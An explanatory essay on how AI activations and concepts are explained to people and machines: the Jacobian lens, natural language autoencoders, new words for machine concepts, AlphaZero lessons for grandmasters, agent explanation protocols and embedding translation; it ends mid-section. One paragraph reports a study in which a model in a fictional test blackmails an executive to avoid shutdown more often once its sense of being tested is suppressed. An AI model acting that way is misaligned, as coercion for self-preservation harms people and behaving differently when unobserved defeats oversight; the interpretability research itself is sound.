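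A language model processes text in many layers. At each layer, it represents its work so far on each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Gurnee and colleagues' tool, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words. To build it, they calculate how a tiny change in the activation at one layer would alter the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. They average this over a thousand prompts:

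J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ for token t. Multiplying an activation by J roughly predicts what it will contribute to the final layer, and the model's usual output step turns this into a score for every token. A word scores highly if activations like this one tend to make the model output it, now or later. Without the averaging, a word might score highly for reasons specific to one prompt.

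Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens lists it at the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" part of the activations with the "ant" part, the model answered 6. Similar swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the model first represents the spider and then uses it to get the number, rather than that the "spider" part simply contains some of the answer "8".

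A single swap can also change several answers. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 such swaps with countries, animals, months and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best with countries and worst with number words.

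### What the words leave out

The part of an activation that the lens can express in a couple of dozen words accounts for at most 10% of the activation's variation, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the representation of each concept into a part that the lens could express and a remainder about 14 times as large. Swapping the first part moved the new item into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

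However, the model can do many things without this part. Given a passage in Spanish, it can name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens listed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so someone using it to explain the continuation would have picked a word that correctly described the passage but didn't identify what kept the output in Spanish.

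In other tasks the relevant words don't appear in the lens at all. The model can break lines of text at a consistent width without any number words appearing there, although they do appear if someone asks how long a line is. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest words for each token across a wide band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell to near zero, but the model could still classify sentiment about as well as before. The forager is also asking about a classification, so if image networks are similar, words like these may be least useful for answering her kind of question.

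The lens also lists only single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that proposes whole phrases and scores how well each one matches the activation. Even then, a list doesn't specify how its items are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a thought about how many legs a spider has, or about eight spiders.

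### Translating activations into sentences

Sentences can express such relations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from these paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair when the reproduction is close to the original.

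They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. The pair starts by learning from summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

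In another test, the researchers edited the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

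The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might produce a description that includes a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the false details usually fit the theme of the text, and that a detail is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes rather than details.

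*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a high reconstruction score doesn't show that a description is true, because the score compares lists of numbers, not claims. A passport number, similarly, identifies a person without describing her. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence for this concern from a similar system built by the researcher Chalnev. The system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers trained on the activations were better than the system at sorting them into categories. Chalnev took the high figure mainly as a sign that the translation from activations to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good.

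### Familiar words for unfamiliar concepts

People who read "spider" or "fake" in a description will take the words in their usual sense, but the model may not use them that way. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models could define words correctly and then misapply them. The risk is greater with a verbaliser and a reconstructor because they train together and could develop their own conventions, as the students did when they settled on "the ice skater" for a tangram. But these conventions would look like ordinary English to an outsider. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable or to have anything to do with the activation's content. To keep the descriptions readable, they rely on the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from the original style of writing, which make a description likely to be good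 English but not necessarily correct.

One reply is to test whether a word has the effects we would expect from its ordinary meaning. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed these and related words from the activations, the model stated that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. These changes would be surprising if "fake" stood for something unrelated to fakery.

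Researchers can also use a description as a lead and look for evidence elsewhere. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model represented the user as someone whose first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English alongside untranslated answers. Those records are evidence of a fault regardless of what the words in the descriptions meant to the model.

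A third approach is to use models whose hidden content the researchers already know. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that their developers had trained to conceal a word. In most cases, the word was revealed by descriptions of how these models' activations differed from the original model's.

These replies are fairly convincing for the concepts they cover, but almost all of those concepts have ordinary names. The secrets were themselves words, and the successful swaps involved things like spiders and France. Suppose somebody trained a verbaliser and a reconstructor on the mushroom network. The verbaliser would have to describe the texture, perhaps as "a rough, scaly cap". If the pair had come to use that phrase only for the texture, the reconstructor could recover the activation almost perfectly, but the forager would take the phrase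 literally and look for a rough, scaly cap.

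## Explaining concepts for which people have no word

Unlike "rough" and "scaly", a new word for the mushroom texture would at least not mislead the forager. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that machines need to learn.

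Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Their example is from 2016, when AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the top professional Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. They suggest that the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no human player had thought of, and that nobody has yet worked out what it was. They expect that even concepts people and machines seem to share, such as whether a text is positive or negative, would differ on closer inspection.

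Their second reason is that words tend to have a useful level of detail. A network's weights describe it in too much detail for anyone to understand. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand, but too vague to help anyone predict or control a chess program. Words that stay in use usually fall between these extremes. People have no word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, because they would rarely need it, and they have only a few words as general as "thing".

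The third reason is confirmation bias. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity matched the sentiment of texts reasonably well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the network has the human concept. Hewitt and colleagues would call it something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered.

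These are good reasons to be careful with familiar words, but a new label doesn't tell anyone what it stands for. Hewitt and colleagues agree that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it, and add that a new word succeeds only if the learner can grasp its concept. The argument about detail also depends on ordinary words surviving because many speakers try words out and drop the ones they don't need. A word newly coined in a laboratory hasn't been tested in this way.

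### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues also reply to several opposing views, including that the gap will close by itself. On this view, language models could once barely write a coherent paragraph and now write poetry and code, so perhaps larger models will end up with the same concepts as people. Hewitt and colleagues answer that a meaningless change to a prompt can still drastically change a model's response, for reasons nobody can follow. They also argue that superhuman systems will widen the gap, because by definition we don't know how to do what those systems do.

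A machine that outperforms people doesn't necessarily have concepts they lack. A chess program could beat people by calculating further ahead with concepts they already have. Machines also seem to arrive at many human concepts without help. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can be accurately read from the internal numbers of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. AlphaZero may also have concepts that people lack.

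Another opposing view is that we already have all the words we need, because a long enough description can convey any concept. Hewitt and colleagues concede that such a description may exist for every concept, but object that it would be cumbersome. People with no word for "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

If the long description exists, then understanding AI with existing words is possible but inconvenient, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. For example, the paper mentions the Dutch word "gezelligheid" as one that English lacks, then explains it in a dozen English words as a kind of warmth and coziness in company. This gives a reader a fair idea of the word, though probably not enough to use it as a Dutch speaker would.

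A description can be inconveniently long for the explainee, but a new word takes effort to learn, whether from a description or from examples. That effort is worthwhile only if the explainee uses the word often enough afterwards. Researchers who study the mushroom network for years might well benefit from a word for the texture, but a forager who asks about a single photograph probably wouldn't.

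Other researchers would prefer a complete map of a network's internal circuits, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for large models. They point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand how it works. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks detail alone is enough, but it shows only that people need summaries, which they could write in existing words.

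### Adding one word to a frozen model

Hewitt and colleagues also propose a way to give a language model a new word. Before a model does anything else with a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method adds a token and trains only its embedding:

1. The researchers add the new token and give it a starting embedding, usually a copy of one for an ordinary word unrelated to the concept.
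2. They put the token in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each request with one response that has the desired quality and one that doesn't.
3. They adjust the numbers in the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of response. They leave the rest of the model frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

In an early test, researchers asked one of Google's Gemma models to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having guessed a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would give a 69% chance after ten guesses. Adding a new word that meant "different from the last answer" made the model's guesses much more varied.

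Another test was meant to teach people something about the model. Gemma rated its own responses, and the researchers trained a word on the ones it rated highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* this kind of good, Gemma refused, as if the recipe might be dangerous. The responses it rated lowest were often refusals. The effect was small, though. Gemma rated answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when the researchers had asked for extremely good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they had asked for the opposite.

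Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model. They trained a separate word for each of seven concepts, using 700 questions with three sampled responses to each, and tried the words on 100 new questions. Their score is the share of the gap that a word closes between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

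share = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score)

For flattery, a larger model rated Gemma's usual answers 1.6 out of 10 and the training examples 8.5. A share of 100% would mean the new word raised the rating of Gemma's answers to 8.5. The table also shows the results when the researchers replaced the new word with a description or synonym based on Gemma's explanation of it.

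| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words worked very well for every concept except long answers. But all seven concepts already have ordinary names, which the researchers used to get the training examples from a stronger model. The results show that a new word can convey a concept to a machine, but they don't test whether people can learn a concept this way. The model could respond to the new words but couldn't output them.

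Examples in the prompt can sometimes convey a concept without any training, though how well this works evidently depends on the explainee. Given ten examples of a concept, Gemma did far worse than it had with the trained word, but the much larger Gemini-2.5-Pro did quite well.

They also trained three words together, for answers that were shorter, contained more numbers, or were more probable according to a Gemini model. The third concept is the only one in these experiments that people would struggle to recognise. Gemma produced more probable answers 67% of the time when asked with the trained word, compared with 28% when given five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better, with 92% success against 74% for the trained word. A trained word therefore seems most useful when a concept is hard to learn from a few examples. But a person can use the word for "more probable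 according to Gemini" without learning what makes an answer probable.

### Asking the model what its new word means

Surprisingly, Gemma could often describe the concepts itself, even though the training examples never did. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalisation. For instance, Gemma described the answers associated with the word for wrong answers as incomplete or incoherent, "like a digital shrug".

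Such a description could be made up. Hewitt and colleagues therefore put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect, a test they call plug-in evaluation. For the long descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions, such as what kinds of responses the new word refers to, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the answers into a single instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, though Gemini contributed to that result. For "like", they suspect that Gemini may have based the instruction on how often Gemma used the word in its replies, rather than on anything Gemma wrote about it.

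A description can pass this test without being a good definition. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, better than the new word itself, but it consisted of instructions to be confused or unhelpful and to answer with random words, strings of characters and misspellings. A model that follows these instructions will certainly give wrong answers, but a person who read them would not learn that the concept was simply incorrect answers, which can be fluent and correctly spelled.

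A different problem with the synonyms is that some seem to describe where the word's embedding started more than what training added to it. The researchers started the word for frequent use of "like" from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms closed at most 5% of the gap. The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate".

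### The word "lack"

The idea of testing descriptions grew out of an informal experiment. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, and they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of it. The list included "absence" and "no", which seemed odd but possibly reasonable, and "lack", which seemed less related. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

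They then made the same request to Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never learned the new word. The median length of its answers fell from 37 sentences to 4. The paper also includes two "lack" recipes for tiramisu. Gemma's ends with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The other, which the paper labels Gemini-2.5-Pro, covers the whole recipe in four short sentences.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that affects machines in the same way as the new word but seems to people to be unrelated to it. They note that "lack" shares no word fragments with "laconic" or any other synonym for brevity they know of. Not every odd request shortens the answers, either, since another of Gemma's suggestions for the same concept, "record", had no effect.

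However, they didn't ask any people for a "lack answer". Some might well guess that it meant an answer with things missing, and keep it short. The two models also come from the same company, so they may share the association because of similar training, and a model from another company might not have it. The experiment is good evidence that a familiar word can affect a model in a way people wouldn't expect from the word's dictionary meaning. It is still unclear whether the effect is unique to machines.

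The case suggests that explanations in plain English can mislead people. If a model used the word "lack" to describe its own behaviour, a reader would know the word but probably draw the wrong conclusion. Plug-in evaluation would not reveal this, because it tests the description on a model, not a person.

### Teaching grandmasters from examples

One way to explain a concept that people have no word for is to show them examples and let them work out what the examples have in common. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach concepts from AlphaZero this way to four of the world's best chess players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), adds the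 number of puzzles each player solved.

The researchers first had to find concepts without knowing what they were looking for. They took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late. In each position, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers assumed that some concept accounts for this preference, and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's internal numbers. They looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

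v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activation along the continuation AlphaZero chose and z⁻ is its activation along one it rejected. In other words, the concept should be at least as strongly present in the chosen line as in the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, so that v contains as little irrelevant information as possible.

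This produced many directions, including some that stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on less than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the final version's moves on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned faster from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
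- **Novelty.** They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games than from its activations on games between grandmasters. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

The two filters together would leave about 17 of 1,000 candidates. But the novelty filter can only show that a pattern is poorly represented in a sample of grandmasters' games, and a grandmaster might know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

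Each grandmaster then received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, and tried to find the best move in each. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name for any of the concepts.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural choice of moving a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreats to e3. The apparently wasted move helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king so much that White can give up the queen in one continuation. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn that shields its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four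 puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

The four players' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12 puzzles, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one of the failures, which involved playing for space while a pawn behind, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but rejected it in a later puzzle because it seemed to let Black keep the extra pawn.

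### How much the study shows

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The standard error that Schut and colleagues give, 0.12, looks too small. If scores rose on 8 concepts, fell on 2 and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the usual calculation gives at least 0.32. The gain could still be more than twice its standard error, so it probably isn't just luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

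The study also had no control group. The researchers compared positions that illustrated a concept with random ones for the earlier version of AlphaZero, but not for the grandmasters, so the grandmasters may only have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they look for such moves anyway. They call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

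Such a comparison matters under a demanding standard for machine learning that goes back to the computer scientist Donald Michie. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a weak learner gets better at predicting, a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong learner communicates it in a form that measurably improves people's performance. The paper recommends teaching as the test of an explanation. If scientists can solve problems after a lesson that they couldn't solve before it, they have probably understood something.

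Michie's order assumes that a machine has to put its knowledge into symbols before it can teach that knowledge. If the grandmasters did learn AlphaZero's concepts, their case is an exception, because nobody had stated the concepts. But the teaching also depended on people, who designed the search for concepts, chose the puzzles and planned the lesson.

Professional Go players have been learning from programs in a similar way for years, by studying their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites evidence that the players have improved since superhuman programs arrived. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used a Go program to estimate how much the fate of each part of the board depended on the others, and combined the results into a measure of tension. When tension is higher, a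 single move can affect more areas. Tension in professional games rose over the period, and after 2016 it was closer to the level in games between strong programs.

This measure is new, so nobody can have taught players to increase it by name. But the rise began after 2008, well before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect it with earlier Go programs that were improving at the time. This is possible, but the study can't separate the programs' influence from other changes in professional Go. The study is much weaker evidence of teaching than the AlphaZero study, which at least tested the same people before and after a lesson.

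Programs may also get better at explaining such moves in words. *AI Finds A Way* reports that models can now justify their actions in English. A justification could still use a familiar word for an unfamiliar idea, so the test would again be whether reading it helps players find better moves in new positions.

### What the grandmasters already shared with AlphaZero

The AlphaZero study is probably the best counterexample to the claim that an explainer needs a word for a concept to teach it. Schut and colleagues go further and claim that the puzzles bypass the need for a common language between people and AI. This is true only if "language" means names for the new concepts. The grandmasters and AlphaZero already shared the board, the pieces, the rules and the aim of winning. The continuations were also written in chess notation, in which "Bg5" means a bishop moves to g5. Chess players agreed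 on this finite set of symbols long before the lesson, and can combine them to record any game.

The players shared more than the rules of chess with AlphaZero. They are in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players and have spent much of their lives solving puzzles grouped by theme, so they knew what sort of thing to look for. Beginners also know what "Bg5" means, but would probably learn little from the same puzzles.

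After seeing AlphaZero's bishop move, one grandmaster wrote that it was clever because it provoked a pawn advance, and that this pawn would then serve as a "hook" for an attack. Ordinary chess terms were enough to explain this move, but they worked less well for describing what the puzzles had in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's, but admit that this may not capture it fully. They also suggest that a truly novel concept may need a new term.

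As with "gavagai", it is hard to know whether a grandmaster learned the concept AlphaZero uses or a different one that leads to the same moves in these positions, especially since each player saw only a handful of puzzles per concept.

Chess is also unusually well suited to teaching by example, because the moves that follow show what a move is for. A player who doubts that the bishop should go to g5 can play through the alternatives and see what goes wrong. Photographs of mushrooms have no equivalent, so the forager could learn from them to recognise the texture, as in the lesson with the forty caps, but not that the network relied on it. Somebody would have to tell her that, but could do it in words she already knows, such as "it was because of what these caps have in common".

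## Explanation between machines

The explainee can also be a machine. Suppose a second network, trained on different photographs, outputs "edible" for the cap that the first network classified as "poisonous". An engineer could end the disagreement by copying the first network's weights over the second's. The two networks would then classify every mushroom the same way, but nobody would have explained anything, and copying would produce the same agreement even if the first network were wrong. Sending only the word "poisonous" would convey the first network's classification without a reason for it.

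An explanation would have to give the second network a reason it can compare with its own reasons, use on other mushrooms, and reject if the reason is bad. This modest standard leaves open whether a machine can understand anything.

Language models can pick up each other's behaviour from messages with no relevant content, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a "student" model on the numbers. The student then sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student had different base models. The numbers therefore seem to work more like a partial copy of the teacher's weights than like a reason, which an unrelated model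 should also be able to use.

### Replying to an explanation

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) proposes PXP, a set of rules for exchanging reasons between agents, which can be people or machines. Each agent must be able to predict a label for a case, explain the prediction, and learn from what it receives. Each also needs a test for whether two predictions match and another for whether two explanations agree.

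One agent starts a session by sending a case with its prediction and explanation. The other compares these with its own and replies with one of four tags, along with its current prediction and explanation:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | RATIFY | REVISE or REFUTE |
| **Predictions differ** | REVISE or REFUTE | REJECT |

When only one of the two comparisons fails, the agent tries to learn from the message. If its new prediction and explanation both fit the sender's, it replies REVISE; otherwise, it replies REFUTE. The two agents continue taking turns under the same rules until one of them ends the session.

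Suppose the first network sends "poisonous, because of the white gills and the ring". The second network also predicted "poisonous", but because of the ring alone, so it updates and replies REVISE. The first then replies RATIFY.

Baskar and colleagues judge from the tags alone whether a session was intelligible. A session is intelligible to an agent if that agent sends at least one RATIFY or REVISE and never sends REJECT. If this holds for both agents, as it does for the two networks here, the session is two-way intelligible. Baskar and colleagues also imagine a lucky machine, which predicts correctly but gives gibberish as its explanation. A person would keep refuting the gibberish, so the session would not be intelligible to her, however often the machine revised.

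An agent that only ever refutes doesn't pass the test, because the tag is the same whether someone has found a mistake in a proof or can't follow it. This makes the test too strict in some cases. Baskar and colleagues apply it to an earlier study in which a radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 chest X-rays, ratifying 17, refuting 11 and rejecting 2. One objection was that the explanation failed to mention an opaque area in the upper right lung consistent with Covid. Nobody could make this objection without understanding the explanation, yet the test counts only the 17 ratified cases as intelligible. Baskar and colleagues' own informal criteria do treat a refutation as a sign of intelligibility.

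The test is also too lenient, because an agent that accepts everything will pass it. One of their examples is PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that interpreted laboratory results. Whenever a pathologist disagreed with its conclusion or its reasons, he corrected it, and the program had to change its rules. In about 120 working days it grew from roughly 200 rules to 950, and it was then right for the right reasons about 92% of the time. This accuracy is good evidence that the corrections were useful, but the REVISE tags are not, because the program had no way to refuse a correction.

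PXP doesn't specify what form explanations take, so it doesn't require words. But it assumes that the agents are "compatible", meaning that whenever one of them judges two explanations to agree, so does the other. Baskar and colleagues describe this as a shared meaning and suggest that agents could establish it in a preliminary exchange, though they don't model that exchange. Without compatibility, they can't guarantee that a session will end. Compatibility doesn't require a shared vocabulary, since agents could in principle have a common standard for when two pictures or two sets of data agree, but PXP still assumes much of what a shared vocabulary is supposed to provide.

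### Trying the rules with a language model

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tried PXP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model diagnosed diseases from X-rays, with a database of experts' reports in place of a human partner. It also proposed ways to synthesise drug molecules, and chemists assessed its proposals. Of 20 sessions on X-rays, 19 were two-way intelligible, as were 17, 18 and 19 sessions in three sets of 20 on molecules.

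Some of this success came from how Mestha and colleagues applied the rules. Neither party could send REJECT until the session had reached a minimum length, so early on even complete disagreement was tagged REVISE or REFUTE. Their procedure also tags a reply REVISE whenever the sender's answer has changed, whereas Baskar and colleagues require the new answer to agree with the other party's. Both sides also used a language model to decide whether two X-ray reports agreed, so the two sides were almost certain to be compatible.

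The exchanges sometimes led to agreement that wasn't there at the start. In one set of 20 sessions on molecules, the chemist and the model agreed within three messages in 8 sessions and after some refuting and revising in another 7. But Mestha and colleagues note that when the model revised without first checking that the change improved its accuracy, a chemist's reply could pass the test for being intelligible to the model without improving the model's performance.

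*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of the rules AI agents use to communicate, describes PXP as a way to measure mutual understanding, but in these trials the tags mostly measured agreement. The trials had human experts or their reports on one side, so they don't show how two language models would do.

### When one model reads another's reasoning

Before they answer, reasoning models write a chain of thought, a text that works towards the answer. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether this text leads other models to the same answer. They used five open models, from Nemotron, with 1.5 billion parameters, to QwQ and DAPO, with 32 billion each.

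The researchers gave one model a question and saved its reasoning. They used a second model to delete any explicit statement of the answer, then put the rest where a third model would normally write its own reasoning. The third model answered the question. In another version, they built the reasoning one sentence at a time. Several models proposed the next sentence, and another model picked the one that best matched its own predictions.

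When models received the same reasoning, their agreement rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% on 100 questions that asked for a clinical value based on a patient's notes. On the other test, which asked for the rule behind five pairs of inputs and outputs, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%. This test scored how similar two answers were rather than whether they were identical.

The models often agreed on a wrong answer. Whether the reasoning helped depended on which model wrote it. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model, got 18% of the medical questions right with no reasoning, 24% with its own reasoning, and 44% with reasoning from the larger GPT-OSS. GPT-OSS got 45% right with no reasoning, but 24% with Nemotron's.

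Agreement can rise even when accuracy does not. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model further on the medical questions, agreement among the five models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. When they trained a Llama model in the same way, both agreement and accuracy rose.

The study is good evidence that a chain of thought can steer models other than the one that wrote it, but it is less clear that it explains anything to them. The second model received the text as if it were its own reasoning, so it had no obvious chance to reply REFUTE, which may be why weak reasoning hurt a stronger model's answers so much. Deleting the answer may also leave a calculation that lacks only its last step, in which case agreement shows little more than that both models can do arithmetic. Finally, the text is about the patient's clinical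 value, not about why the first model gave its answer. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers doubt whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer.

They also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning from four of these set-ups. The researchers tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement among models. This hints that the same qualities help both people and models, but the comparison covered only four set-ups, and the participants rated the texts without having to use them.

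All five models use English, so the study can't show whether they need a shared vocabulary. Even with a shared vocabulary and an identical text, they disagreed on about a third of the medical questions. The reasoning was often wrong, so some of that disagreement may have come from a model correctly rejecting it.

### Translating without a dictionary

Machines can communicate with each other without words. Many search programs store each passage of text as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. A model gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings, but two models' lists for the same passage usually look unrelated, because each model arranges its numbers in its own way.

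The obvious way to translate between them is to collect passages that both models have embedded and use the pairs as a bilingual dictionary. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, managed without any pairs. They took embeddings of a million passages from one model and embeddings of a million different passages from the other. They then trained a program, vec2vec, to translate in both directions through a common intermediate form. The training rewards translations that meet these conditions:

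- A second network, trained to spot translations, can't tell them from the target model's real embeddings.
- Translating an embedding into the other model's form and back again returns roughly the original numbers.
- Passages that were close together before translation are still close together afterwards.

It is a little like lining up two unlabelled population maps, one of them turned sideways. The maps may show different households, but the cities and empty areas form the same pattern.

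To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues translated the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real embeddings from the target model was the right one. They tried 20 combinations of source and target model. In 14 of these, the untranslated embeddings almost never found the right passage, while vec2vec found it between 82% and 100% of the time. The other six combinations are a weak test of the method because they involved three models built on the same older model, BERT, and the untranslated embeddings already worked almost perfectly.

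Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions from web users and answers from Wikipedia, and it did worse on other kinds of text. For one combination of models, the success rate was 84% on passages like those in training, 53% on tweets and 1% on medical records. The translated embeddings of the records were on average about as close to their targets as those of the other texts, so the records may resemble each other so much that a small error is enough to match an embedding to the wrong one. Training is also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

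For the 14 combinations, this is strong evidence against the premise that only a symbol from a shared dictionary can link two encodings. Parameshwara and colleagues had proved that a translation exists under ideal conditions, and vec2vec finds one in practice. But it requires a third party with a large sample of embeddings from both models. The models were also all trained on human writing, and this common training is something like the shared experience from which Achille and Soatto expect a dictionary to emerge.

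Translating an embedding is also different from explaining something. If the passage is an explanation, its translation may preserve much of the meaning, but somebody had to write the explanation first. If a similar method works for images, the mushroom networks could use it to match their representations of the cap. The second network would then have the first one's representation of the texture, but not the information that the texture led to "poisonous".

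### When one agent's concepts must fit into another's

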